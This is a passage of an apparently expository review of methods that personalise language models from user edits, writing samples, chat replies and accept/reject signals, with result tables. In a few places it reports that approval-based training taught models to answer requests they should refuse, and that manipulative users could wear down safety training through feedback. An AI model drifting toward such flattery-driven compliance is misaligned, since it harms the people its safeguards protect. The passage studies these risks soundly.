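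An individual writer agreed with the reward model more often when the score difference was larger, siding with it 55% of the time when the gap was at most half a point and 80% when it was above three points. When the researchers applied a professional's edits to a paragraph one at a time, the median score rose by about 0.2 with each edit, although the model had been trained only on paragraphs with all of the edits or none. The researchers had to add 180 paragraphs by published authors to the training data for the model to score outstanding human prose, because corrected AI drafts contained no examples of it.

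## Can a system learn one person's taste from a few edits or samples?

Fine-tuning on everyone's edits produces one policy for all users, which works poorly when one user wants chatty emails and another wants terse ones. A developer could fine-tune a separate model for each user, but *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) points out that this gets expensive with millions of users. The fine-tuning may also invalidate the results of safety tests, which developers run beforehand. The paper instead proposes keeping the weights fixed and having a language model read the user's edits, describe in words what the user seems to prefer, and add that description to the prompt for later drafts.

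### Writing the preference down

Gao and colleagues call this framework PRELUDE. Their paper also introduced the summary and email tasks that Misra and colleagues later reused. In each round, the assistant guesses a description of the user's preference, then writes a draft, which the user edits. The assistant tries to keep the total edit distance over all rounds low. It can learn from every use, so there is no separate training phase. The framework assumes that a hidden preference drives the edits, that words can describe it, and that it may vary with the context. For example, someone might want a formal tone for colleagues and an informal one for family.

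Their algorithm, CIPHER, repeats five steps:

1. Convert the new context into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts, and find the k most similar contexts from earlier rounds.
2. Have a language model merge the descriptions stored with those contexts into one.
3. Put the merged description in the prompt and write the draft.
4. Compare the draft with the user's edited version. If the edit distance exceeds a threshold, have the language model describe the preference that best explains the change. Otherwise, keep the description from step 3.
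5. Store the description with the context's vector.

Without the threshold in step 4, a language model asked to explain an edit that changed nothing would answer that the user has no preferences, when in fact the draft already satisfied them.

To test CIPHER, Gao and colleagues used GPT-4 to act as the assistant, write the descriptions and simulate the user. The simulated user had a hidden list of preferences for each of five kinds of document to summarise and four kinds of email to write. For emails about a personal problem, the list was "informal, conversational, short, no closing". The simulated user first checked whether a draft satisfied the relevant list and edited it only if it didn't. Without this check, GPT-4 edited every draft, including the good ones.

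The table gives the total edit distance over 200 rounds. All the methods that search for similar contexts retrieve five of them, using MPNET to compute the vectors.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description, inferred from the first few rounds | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| One description, updated every round | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Past edits in the prompt | 38,560 | 32,405 |
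| Past edits in the prompt, with a description inferred on the spot | 40,747 | 24,292 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| The true preference in the prompt | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced the editing needed on summaries by 32% and on emails by 68%, or 73% when a different model computed the vectors. For summaries, it also used less than half as many tokens as putting past edits in the prompt. Using one description of the user's preferences for every kind of document made summaries worse than not learning at all.

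The descriptions were only roughly right. For summaries, CIPHER's description was closest to the correct one of five preference lists in 48% of rounds, compared with 20% for guessing. For emails, the version whose drafts needed the least editing had the least accurate descriptions of the four versions tested, at 36% compared with 25% for guessing. A description can evidently improve the drafts without closely matching the user's preference.

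Only a small part of the evaluation involved people. Seven evaluators compared 15 pairs of summaries, and in 73% of the pairs the majority preferred CIPHER's summary to the one written with past edits in the prompt. Three others edited summaries to fit a preference the researchers gave them. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of those written from the true preference. None of them was applying their own taste. A bigger concern is that every simulated preference began as a short list of words, so the test could not include preferences that can't be put into words.

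### One deletion, two descriptions

Step 4 is to find the preference that best explains an edit, but often several explain it equally well. Suppose the assistant drafts an email to a colleague, asking about her holiday in the first paragraph and moving a meeting in the second. If the user deletes the first paragraph, it could mean that they prefer shorter emails or that they prefer less personal ones.

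In the Boltzmann model, this edit doesn't help distinguish the two descriptions if both give the user the same gain from deleting the paragraph. With κ = 1 and a gain of 2, the probability of deleting the paragraph rather than keeping it is 0.881 under either description, so the odds between the descriptions don't change, and they still wouldn't if the user deleted ten more holiday paragraphs.

To tell the descriptions apart, the assistant needs a draft for which they predict different edits. Suppose the next email contains nothing personal but has a paragraph explaining why the meeting moved. A user who wants short emails gains 2 by deleting it. A user who only dislikes personal content finds the explanation useful and loses 2 by deleting it.

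| What the user does next | If "shorter" is right | If "less personal" is right | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes another holiday paragraph | 0.881 | 0.881 | Even |
| Deletes the explanation | 0.881 | 0.119 | 7.4 to 1 for "shorter" |
| Keeps the explanation | 0.119 | 0.881 | 7.4 to 1 for "less personal" |

Replacing a personal line with an impersonal one of the same length would also favour "less personal", since the edit saves no space. Keeping the explanation is weaker evidence if the user is a weak one, like those Misra and colleagues simulated, who may have just let it pass.

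CIPHER stores one description per edit without recording how uncertain it is, and that description affects the next draft the user sees. If CIPHER stores "less personal", the next draft may well include the explanation, and a user who wanted brevity will delete it, which corrects the mistake. If it stores "short and impersonal", the next draft leaves out both the explanation and the personal paragraph. A user who wanted only brevity might have enjoyed a friendly line but probably won't bother to add one, so the draft comes back almost unedited and CIPHER keeps the description.

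### Letting the user correct the description

A user who can read the description can settle the question directly by changing "shorter" to "less personal". This is the main attraction of putting preferences into words. Gao and colleagues mention this option but didn't test it.

In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) tested a similar idea with about 900 people, using choices instead of edits. Each participant made 20 choices, either between two actions in a moral dilemma or between two films. A language model had already named ten dimensions for each domain, such as privacy for the dilemmas and emotional depth for the films. The preference model predicted held-out choices more accurately when restricted to those ten dimensions than when restricted to ten random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. So dimensions that people can name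 help predict what they will choose.

Some participants also saw three of the model's guesses after each choice and could correct them. The benefit of these corrections was smaller and less consistent. When people could only accept or remove a guess, accuracy rose by a further 4.5 points for dilemmas but didn't improve for films. When they could change how strongly the guess said they liked something, it rose by 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films. The corrections helped most when the model had seen only a few choices. In both versions and for both topics, participants preferred the summary of their taste that used their corrections, even though accepting or removing guesses hadn't improved the predictions for films. A user's approval of a description is therefore poor evidence that it will produce better drafts.

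*Promptile* (2026) treats what users do with a stored description of their preferences as further implicit feedback. The system saves fragments of preferences from past prompts and suggests them for new ones. If a user keeps rewriting a fragment, the system saves the new wording. If they often remove a fragment in a particular situation, the system suggests it less in similar situations.

Some edits don't belong in a description of one person's taste. Jeong and colleagues label each edit to a medical note with a description of the clinician's intent and a judgement of whether most clinicians would make the same change. An edit that most would make can improve the model for everyone, while one that reflects a clinician's own style is better used only for that clinician.

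### Starting from what the person wrote unaided

An edited draft still contains much of the assistant's wording. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects style, using tasks such as wedding vows and apology letters. The 81 participants edited AI drafts for some tasks and wrote the others themselves. The researchers then compared the texts using a neural network trained to recognise authors by their style. Editing moved the drafts towards the participant's own style more than towards other people's, but the edited texts were still much closer to AI writing than to what the participant wrote alone. Participants nevertheless rated their edited and unaided texts as equally representative of their style.

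The participants may have left some AI phrasing in because they didn't notice it or because they didn't care about it, and Baumler and colleagues can't tell which. Either way, a system that learns only from edits will treat the leftover phrasing as something the user chose. The tasks that people edited also differed from those they wrote alone, which may exaggerate the gap between their edited and unaided writing.

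*Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by learning from texts the user writes without seeing a draft. Its method, PROSE, extends an approach that *PREDICT* (2024) tried on writing and on a second task, PICK UP. The assistant does the same task as the user, and a language model compares the two texts and revises its description of the user's preferences. The assistant then rewrites its text from the new description. These steps repeat until the description stops changing, for at most five rounds. PROSE then splits the description into parts, such as "use emojis", has a language model score how well the user's earlier texts support each part, and drops those with low scores. In the example of the deleted paragraph, this check could reject "shorter" if the user's own emails tend to be long.

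Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also built a new test, PLUME, because they found PRELUDE too easy. Some of PRELUDE's preferences, such as "clear", describe what language models do anyway, and several lists repeat the same request for brevity. PLUME's preferences for news articles include features that a model is unlikely to produce by chance, such as a simile and ampersands in place of "and". PLUME also replaces edit distance as the main measure, since two drafts written from the same preferences can differ a lot in wording. Instead, a language model rates how well a text shows each preference, from −2 to 2.

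Given five samples from each simulated user, CIPHER scored 0.14 and PROSE scored 1.07, averaged over four language models. Writing with no information about the user scored −1.00, and writing from the true preferences scored 1.83. Most of PROSE's gain over a single guess from the sample came from the repeated comparison, while checking against earlier texts added little. Putting the user's samples directly in the prompt scored 1.37, better than any inferred description, and combining the samples with PROSE's description scored 1.49. Sixteen human judges preferred the combination to samples alone 69% of the time.

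Samples in the prompt worked better than PROSE's descriptions for preferences about overall form, because the language models were poor at naming the form. When the true preference was to write in the style of a tweet, they listed features of tweets, such as emojis and one or two hashtags. The descriptions worked better for preferences about tone, such as "be sharply critical". They also needed only about a tenth as many prompt tokens as the samples, although inferring them took far more computation.

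### Fine-tuning on a handful of examples

A system can also use samples to update the model's weights. Supervised fine-tuning on a few texts tends to overfit, and a single user won't label thousands of comparisons. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) presents DITTO, a method that creates its own comparisons by assuming that the user's demonstrations are better than anything the model writes.

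DITTO starts with a short round of SFT on the demonstrations. The model then writes several responses to each prompt, and DPO trains it to prefer the demonstration to each of them. Seven demonstrations with ten responses per prompt give 70 pairs. After some training, the model writes new responses and the process repeats. About 70% of the pairs compare a demonstration with a recent response, and 20% compare one with an older response. The other 10% treat a newer response as better than an older one, assuming the model has been improving. The reference policy stays fixed throughout. When the researchers updated it every round, DITTO's win rate against other versions of the method fell from 70% to 46%.

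Shaikh and colleagues tested DITTO on texts by 20 authors, using seven training texts from each, and had GPT-4 judge which output sounded more like the author. In a separate study, 16 people each supplied four emails and then chose between outputs for new tasks without knowing which method had produced them. The researchers used SFT and DITTO to train Mistral 7B, a much smaller model than GPT-4. The table gives each method's average win rate against the others, in per cent.

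| Method | Emails and blogs | News articles | User study |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 31.9 | 19.4 | 27.3 |
| GPT-4, prompt written by the user | Not tested | Not tested | 46.9 |
| GPT-4, examples in the prompt | 63.9 | 53.7 | 51.6 |
| SFT | 56.8 | 73.9 | 55.5 |
| DITTO | 71.7 | 82.5 | 68.8 |

The user-written prompts are the closest thing here to a verbal description of taste, and they come from the users themselves. Many of the participants were PhD students with prompting experience, and they could revise their prompts after seeing the results. Their prompts still did slightly worse than giving the model four example emails, and much worse than fine-tuning on those emails. One of the researchers also labelled 500 comparisons, and training on them did not match DITTO with four demonstrations. This result comes from one person's data, but it suggests that a few good examples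 can be more useful than hundreds of comparisons.

Nobody can read what a system has learned by changing the weights, so a user who finds DITTO's emails too blunt can't look up the cause and delete it, and has to supply more examples. The training also affects other tasks. After learning one person's emails, some models refused to write programs, with replies such as "I have no idea how to write code." DITTO stores what it learns in a small add-on to the model, and switching the add-on off for other tasks fixed this. But the system then has to decide when to use it, much as CIPHER has to decide which stored descriptions apply.

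### Style that prompts don't reach

*PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) tested how far a prompt can move a model towards one person's style. Qwen 3 32B wrote posts in the manner of 50 bloggers, and the author-recognition network that Baumler and colleagues used scored how similar they were to each blogger's real posts. Two sets of posts by the same blogger scored 0.756 on average, and sets by two different bloggers scored 0.626. The model's posts scored 0.484 when it had no information about the blogger, 0.502 with a written profile of their style, and 0.508 with five of their posts. By this measure, the model's imitations were less similar to a blogger's writing than another blogger's posts were.

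A language model judge gave a different result. It checked each text for five traits it had picked from the blogger's posts, and found 54% of them in texts written from a profile, against 38% in texts with no personalisation. But it found only 43% in the blogger's own posts. Sawant's explanation is that the test is circular, because a language model wrote the profile in the same way that the judge chose the traits. The ratings in PLUME have a similar weakness, because they also measure how well a text follows a list of traits. A second 32-billion-parameter model, GLM-4, also fell short of the human scores, though stronger models may do better. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) found that language models struggle to imitate everyday authors from a few samples, and notes that a few sliders rarely capture a personal style.

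The edits in Baumler and colleagues' study suggest why. People changed "cozy" to "comfortable" and "assistance" to "help", or used punctuation in their own way. Each of these habits would be easy to describe, but a style consists of many of them, and few people could list their own.

A model can learn such habits through fine-tuning if it has enough text. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), trained writers and language models imitated award-winning authors. When the models had only a prompt with instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the human imitations for style. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on each author's complete works, the same readers chose the AI's version about 74% of the time. An AI detector caught 3% of the fine-tuned model's texts, compared with 97% of the prompted models' texts.

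Few users have several published books to train on. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports that this kind of fine-tuning took 583 times as many tokens as prompting. In the experiment, authors with more text didn't get better imitations, so the full amount may not be necessary. But judging by the training costs, even the smallest set had nearly a million tokens, so we can't tell from these results how much less would be enough. DITTO's results with seven texts are encouraging, although they come from GPT-4's judgements and a study of 16 people.

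## What can be learned from how users reply to a response?

Chatbot users often ask for changes instead of editing the text themselves. If an email draft is too stiff, they type "less formal, please". Like an edit, this message shows that something was wrong with the draft, but it doesn't contain the email the user wanted. A learning method has to determine whether the message was about the draft at all, and then infer what the user wanted instead.

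*UPSHIFT* (2026), a paper on adapting a model to one user from their past chats, states an assumption behind this kind of learning: when a user's message contains feedback, the response after it is, on average, better for that user than the one before. This resembles the assumption behind coactive learning, except that the model rewrites the response. The assumption can fail in any single conversation because the model may misunderstand the message, or the user may have moved on to the next step of the task or changed their goal.

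### Five kinds of reply

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, read 223 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million chats with 25 language models. They found 101 cases of feedback in 77 of these conversations and sorted the cases into five kinds. The examples below are for the email assistant.

| Kind of reply | Example | Cases |
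|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "I wanted an email telling Maria the meeting has moved" | 37 |
| Asks for clarification | "Are you sure it's Thursday?" | 24 |
| Points out an error and corrects it | "No, the meeting is on Thursday" | 18 |
| Points out an error without correcting it | "That's wrong" | 13 |
| Positive feedback | "Great, thanks" | 9 |

Users complain more often than they give thanks because only a complaint may get them a better response. The scheme leaves out users who notice an error but carry on without mentioning it, since someone reading the conversation can't recognise those cases without already knowing about the error.

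It is hard to tell feedback from a new request. Someone who gets an email in English and then asks for it in Spanish may be complaining or may need both. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify the messages in WildChat, a set of about a million ChatGPT conversations from people who got free access in return for sharing their logs. Of the messages after the first, 55% were new requests and 36% were further attempts at the same request with some feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found far more feedback in 34 WildChat conversations labelled by hand, including 30 of the 34 second messages and 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. The two studies are closer on long conversations, where GPT-4o put 83% of messages after the fifth turn in the feedback group.

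### Finding feedback in a million chats

To extract feedback automatically, Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave a language model, Mixtral 8x7B, a whole conversation and the definitions of the five kinds. The model had to quote each piece of feedback and name its kind, and a script discarded any quote that didn't appear in the user's messages. On the hand-labelled conversations, the model returned 134 pieces. Of these, 58 were correct, a little over half of the 101 real cases. The model needed the definitions. When the researchers asked only for text that showed how satisfied the user was, it returned 693 pieces and none matched. Many were the user's original request, which came before any response.

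The method produced 173,859 examples from the full collection, with about 15 negative examples for every positive one. Liu and colleagues wrote a better prompt for GPT-4o-mini, but the model still found only 36% of the feedback when it had to label every message in a conversation. Of what it flagged, 61% was correct. Both models are weak by 2026 standards.

The simplest way to use these labels is to fine-tune a model on the responses that users liked. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did this with Mistral 7B and about 8,400 responses, and GPT-4 rated the result better than the original model in 78% of comparisons. But the original had not been trained to chat, and fine-tuning it on the same number of random responses from the same logs gave 75%, so choosing responses that users liked added only 3 points. When the model was also trained to avoid disliked responses, the figure rose from 78% to 79%.

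Rewarding approval is also risky. Liu and colleagues found that prompts whose responses users praised were slightly more toxic than random prompts. When they read the conversations, they saw users praising the model for answering requests it should have refused. A model trained to earn such praise would learn to refuse less often.

### Rewriting the response

A label of "liked" or "disliked" also discards most of what the user wrote. "Less formal, please" specifies how the email should change, and a language model can usually act on it. Jin and colleagues, mostly at Meta, build on this in a method they call reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI), which has two versions.

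The first version applies when the user's reply contains feedback. The model uses the reply to rewrite its response, and DPO trains it to prefer the rewrite to the original. The prompt in each pair includes a persona, which is a language model's summary of the user's preferences from their earlier conversations. The persona resembles CIPHER's descriptions, but this method also changes the model's weights. The researchers drop pairs in which a reward model scores the rewrite lower than the original, as well as pairs that fail a general quality filter.

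The second version covers requests that got no useful reply. The model writes 64 responses, and an existing reward model scores each one given the user's persona. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a pair for DPO. Through the persona, the user's history affects training even when they said nothing about this response.

For training, the researchers kept the users' messages from WildChat but replaced ChatGPT's responses with ones from Llama 3.1 8B, the model they were training. The users' complaints were therefore about ChatGPT's responses rather than Llama's, though Llama generated its responses with the surrounding conversation as context.

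They then tested each model on the last five conversations of 100 users. They used OpenAI's o3 to judge, based on the user's earlier history, whether that user would prefer the model's response to ChatGPT's original.

| Training | Win rate against ChatGPT's response |
|---|---|
| None | 32.5% |
| Rewrites made without the user's reply | 46.3% |
| Rewrites guided by the user's reply | 52.0% |
| Reward model without the persona | 47.9% |
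| Reward model with the persona | 51.3% |

Most of the improvement came without any information about the user. The reply added 5.7 points to what rewriting alone achieved, and the persona added 3.4 to what the reward model achieved. Filtering mattered more than either, since without it the gain from guided rewrites in the user evaluation fell from 23.4 points to 2.5. Jin and colleagues blame the drop on low-quality prompts, harmful feedback and feedback that contradicts the user's earlier request. Ten human judges preferred the two versions to the untrained Llama 73% and 74% of the time, but they didn't compare them with the versions that used no information about the user.

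Variety among users helped as well. Training on conversations from 1,268 people gave better results than training on the same amount of data from ten people.

### Scoring each word in hindsight

A rewrite costs an extra response, and DPO then reduces the difference between two long texts to a single preference. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without the rewrite. They put the user's reply in the prompt and check how likely the model would now be to write each token of the response it has already given. For the i-th token of response y to conversation x, with reply o, the training signal is

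A_i = log[ π(y_i | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(y_i | x, earlier tokens) ]

If the reply makes a token less likely, A_i is negative and training lowers that token's probability. If it makes the token more likely, training raises it.

In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and tells the model to answer YES or NO. The model writes "YES, water is wet." and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities below are made up to show how the calculation works.

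| Next token | Without the reply | With the reply | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "YES" | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| A comma after "YES" | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 |
| Stopping after "YES" | 0.40 | 0.95 | +0.86 |

The model wrote the comma, so training lowers the comma's probability, which raises the probability of stopping. It barely changes the probability of "YES". Supervised fine-tuning on this response would have made every token more likely, and a single negative score would have made every token less likely, including the correct answer. The reply may hardly change the probability of later words such as "water", because the method scores them given that the comma is already there, when a short answer is no longer possible.

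These updates, averaged over the tokens the model might write, reduce the KL divergence between its predictions without the reply and its predictions with it. In the example, the divergence after "YES" starts at 1.14 and reaches zero once the model ends its response there 95% of the time without seeing the reply. The method is called self-distillation because the model learns to imitate how it would itself have answered if it had seen the reply.

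The method depends on the model treating the user's reply as an instruction, so the wording of the prompt matters. A complaint about wordiness is also evidence that the response was wordy. A model that simply predicted how such conversations go would therefore give "YES, water is wet." a higher probability after seeing the complaint, and training would reinforce the mistake. To avoid this, the prompt presents the reply as a future message and tells the model to use it to guide its answer.

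A_i has the form of the log-ratio reward, with the same model in the numerator and denominator. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions about the user and the model, the log-ratio for a whole response equals the user's reward minus a normalising term, log Z(x, y). Unlike the log Z(x) in DPO, this term can depend on the response, so it may not cancel when two responses are compared.

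To test the method, they trained four models on 14,000 WildChat conversations that an earlier project had selected because they contained feedback. The conversations gave about 50,000 replies. The table shows scores before and after training. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a language model to compare responses to general instructions, IFEval checks whether a response obeys explicit instructions, and the last two columns show scores on the two halves of Arena-Hard v2.

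| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Hard prompts (maths and code) | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 |
| Olmo3-7B after SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 |
| Olmo3-7B after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 |

Most of the gains are small, and although Qwen3-4B improved a lot on AlpacaEval, it got worse at maths and code. The researchers suggest that smaller or less well-trained models interpret the replies less reliably. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on the logged responses, which GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written, lowered its AlpacaEval score to 18.9, so the gains didn't come from copying those responses.

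They also trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 randomly chosen conversations. Its AlpacaEval score still rose, to 50.7, but its score on hard prompts fell to 13.4. Unfiltered logs do so little damage partly because irrelevant replies produce almost no signal. When a user requested an email and then asked "What is 27*4?", the probabilities of the email's words barely changed, but when a user asked for a formal rewrite, "Hey", "Quick" and "Just" became much less likely.

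The same updates can adapt a model to one person. After 50 replies from a simulated user who liked concise, casual, beginner-friendly responses, Qwen3-4B beat its original version more than 85% of the time. When the simulated user switched to the opposite taste after 250 replies, the model soon adapted. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that it would also adapt to a manipulative user, because the method can't distinguish a fair complaint from an attempt to wear down the model's safety training.

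### Separating the verdict from the correction

Users' replies can show whether the model did well ("Thanks, looks good"), and some also show what it should have done instead ("You should have checked the file first"). Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, extract these two kinds of information separately. Their system trains the model behind OpenClaw, an agent that carries out tasks on the user's own computer, while people are using the agent.

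After each reply, a judge model rates the agent's last action several times as good (+1), bad (−1) or neither (0). The majority rating is the evaluative signal, an ordinary reward for the whole response. The judge also condenses any usable correction it finds in the reply into a short hint. The agent's model then rescores its response with the hint in the prompt, and the change in token probabilities is the directive signal. This is close to hindsight self-distillation, but with the hint in place of the raw reply. The training loss is the sum of the losses from the two signals.

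A bad hint can change the model's token probabilities drastically and destabilise training. The system therefore generates several hints and picks the one that least changes the model's set of most likely tokens. It also caps how much any one token's log-probability difference can contribute.

The researchers tested this with three simulated users who gave the agent schoolwork. A student wanted homework that didn't look machine-written, a teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher wanted friendly feedback. None stated their preference in their first message. The researchers counted how many sessions it took before the agent's first response met the preference three times in a row.

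| Method | One model for all three users | A separate model for each |
|---|---|---|
| Both signals | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Evaluative signal only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Directive signal only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0, which stores notes and leaves the weights alone | 14.5 | 15.1 |

The directive signal contains more information but is available less often, which may be why it was so slow when used alone. Combining the signals was clearly better than stored notes only when the three users shared a model. Those users had different jobs, so one user's preference never had to override another's. Their preferences, such as the absence of bold text or the presence of "well done!", were also easy to detect, and a real user's preferences would rarely be so clear-cut. The choice of hint mattered too. In a test with a larger model, choosing hints at random took 16.1 sessions, slightly worse than using no hints.

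When a task has a checkable result, the user's reply can supplement a verifiable reward. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) uses the simulated user's next message to judge the agent's preceding steps, but the main reward still comes from completing the task. This raised average scores across nine domains, though most of the gain came from telecoms, where users' reactions were especially informative, and scores fell in some domains.

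### Is the feedback too noisy to use?

Liu and colleagues doubt that the content of users' replies helps much. They took prompts whose responses had drawn a complaint. GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, wrote two new responses to each prompt, one from the prompt alone and one from the prompt, the original response and the complaint. A reward model comparing the two chose the response informed by the complaint 48% of the time when it was also given the complaint, and 19% of the time when it wasn't.

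They also fine-tuned two older models on each set of responses. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions written by people, while WildBench has longer and more detailed requests from real users.

| Model and source of prompts | MT-Bench: prompt only | MT-Bench: with complaint | WildBench: prompt only | WildBench: with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
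| Mistral 7B, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Vicuna 7B, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral 7B, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints helped in three of four cases on MT-Bench and hurt in all four on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, and that a model trained to guess unstated wishes may follow those requests less closely.

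However, their comparison changes two things at once. The model given the complaint was also given a weaker model's failed response, and may have stuck too closely to it. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) avoid this by showing the original response in both conditions and varying only the feedback. They also argue that the usual way of comparing responses is biased against feedback.

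The researchers planted errors in good responses so that they would know for certain what was wrong with each one. For example, they deleted the condition from a database command so that it erased every user instead of only the inactive ones. A language model wrote a short complaint about each error, like one a user might type. A large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) then revised the responses with and without the complaint. The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 complaints from real conversations.

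Gemini 3.1 Pro read the feedback and judged whether each revision addressed it. In a separate test, it compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback. The last column covers only the cases where the revision made with feedback fixed the problem and the other didn't, so the revision made with feedback should have won the comparison.

| Data and model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the fixed response |
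|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, large model | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted errors, small model | 49.2% | 80.8% | 80.9% |
| Real feedback, large model | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real feedback, small model | 26% | 53% | 54% |

When the judge compared an original response with the same response plus a planted error, it chose the original at least 96% of the time. But it missed the error when the two texts also differed in other ways. When models had no complaint to work from, they made more changes to tone and formatting, and the judge seems to have favored the more polished text.

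A further test suggests why. Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of revisions by the small model in which only one had fixed the planted error. It picked the fixed revision 88% of the time when it had been able to fix the same error unaided, and 72% when it had needed the complaint. A model that can't find an error may also be worse at noticing that someone else has fixed it. If so, language models are worst at recognising the value of user feedback in the cases where it helps most.

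For planted errors this is convincing, because the right answer is known and human annotators mostly agreed with the judge about what had been fixed. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for 63 cases of real feedback. The rise from 70% to 89% and from 26% to 53% therefore depends on a measure that people often disagreed with. No human checked which revision was better overall, because the annotators found the responses too long and specialised to compare.

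A second reason to discount the 34% is that some of the feedback may express personal wishes that the original request didn't mention. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, a revision with cheese fails to address the feedback. But it is still a good answer to the original request, and a judge who never saw the second message would be right to like it. To exclude such cases, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash keep only feedback that would improve the answer for anyone who asked the same question. It kept 47.9% of the feedback, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its decisions. But the last column contains only complaints that the revising model failed to anticipate, and personal wishes are the hardest to anticipate, so any that the filter missed are probably concentrated there.

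The bias they found probably explains part of the 19% in the earlier study, where the reward model wasn't given the complaint either. It doesn't easily explain the WildBench results, since GPT-4 scored both benchmarks and usually favoured the complaint-trained models on the other benchmark. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested only whether feedback helps a model revise a given response. They expect the benefit to carry over to training, but a model can follow "make it vegan" correctly in one conversation and still learn the wrong lesson when trained on it.

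### Which replies should change the model for everyone?

That wrong lesson would be to make all pasta recipes vegan. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, try to prevent it by splitting each reply into separate points and checking, for each point, whether a response to the original request must satisfy it to be fully correct. If the user asked for an email saying Thursday and the draft said Tuesday, "it's Thursday" passes this test and counts as a fix. "Make it friendlier" counts as an optional refinement, because a less friendly email could still have met the request. "Now write one to Tom" gives no information about how to improve the first email, so the method ignores it.

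In real conversations, Qwen3-8B classified 19% of the points as fixes, 43% as refinements and 38% as unusable. Only the fixes change the model's default behaviour, through hindsight self-distillation. The refinements train a second component, which reads each new response and decides whether to suggest a change. Its training examples include some where no change is needed. Without these, it suggested changes too often, and the IFEval score fell from 69.7 to 57.6.

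On a benchmark with simulated feedback, the full method raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, while self-distillation on whole replies reached 49.6. Training on real conversations gave smaller improvements. Another model, Ministral 3 14B, gained 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval 2.0. On held-out requests from the same source as the training conversations, its win rate against the logged responses rose by only about 1 point.

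Li and colleagues attribute part of this difference to the feedback itself. They had a language model check whether the first piece of feedback in each task was relevant, specific and actionable, and whether it identified the problem. Feedback from simulated users met all four conditions in 97% of tasks, compared with 50% for real users. The gap barely narrowed, to 97% against 54%, when the two sets were matched by type of task. The fast personalisation in the self-distillation and OpenClaw experiments relied on simulated users, so it would probably be slower with real ones.

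## What happens when a product trains on what its users keep and reject?

Most users never say what was wrong with an output. They keep it or get rid of it, and a busy product can record millions of these decisions a day. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trains two of its models on these decisions. One of the models, Tab, predicts a programmer's next change to the code and suggests it. The programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key, or ignore it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles over 400 million requests a day.

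### When to suggest nothing

An unwanted suggestion is distracting, so Tab has to learn when to suggest nothing. Sometimes there isn't enough information to tell what the programmer will do next, however good the model is. GitHub's Copilot, an earlier product, handled this with a separate small model that estimated from 11 features whether a suggestion was worth showing. Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%.

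Jackson and colleagues put the decision into the reward instead. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion's average reward is positive only when p, its chance of being accepted, is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance earns 0.15 on average, while one with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so showing nothing is better in the second case. The model never has to report an estimate of p. Training makes suggestions less likely in situations where programmers usually reject them, until the model mostly shows nothing there.

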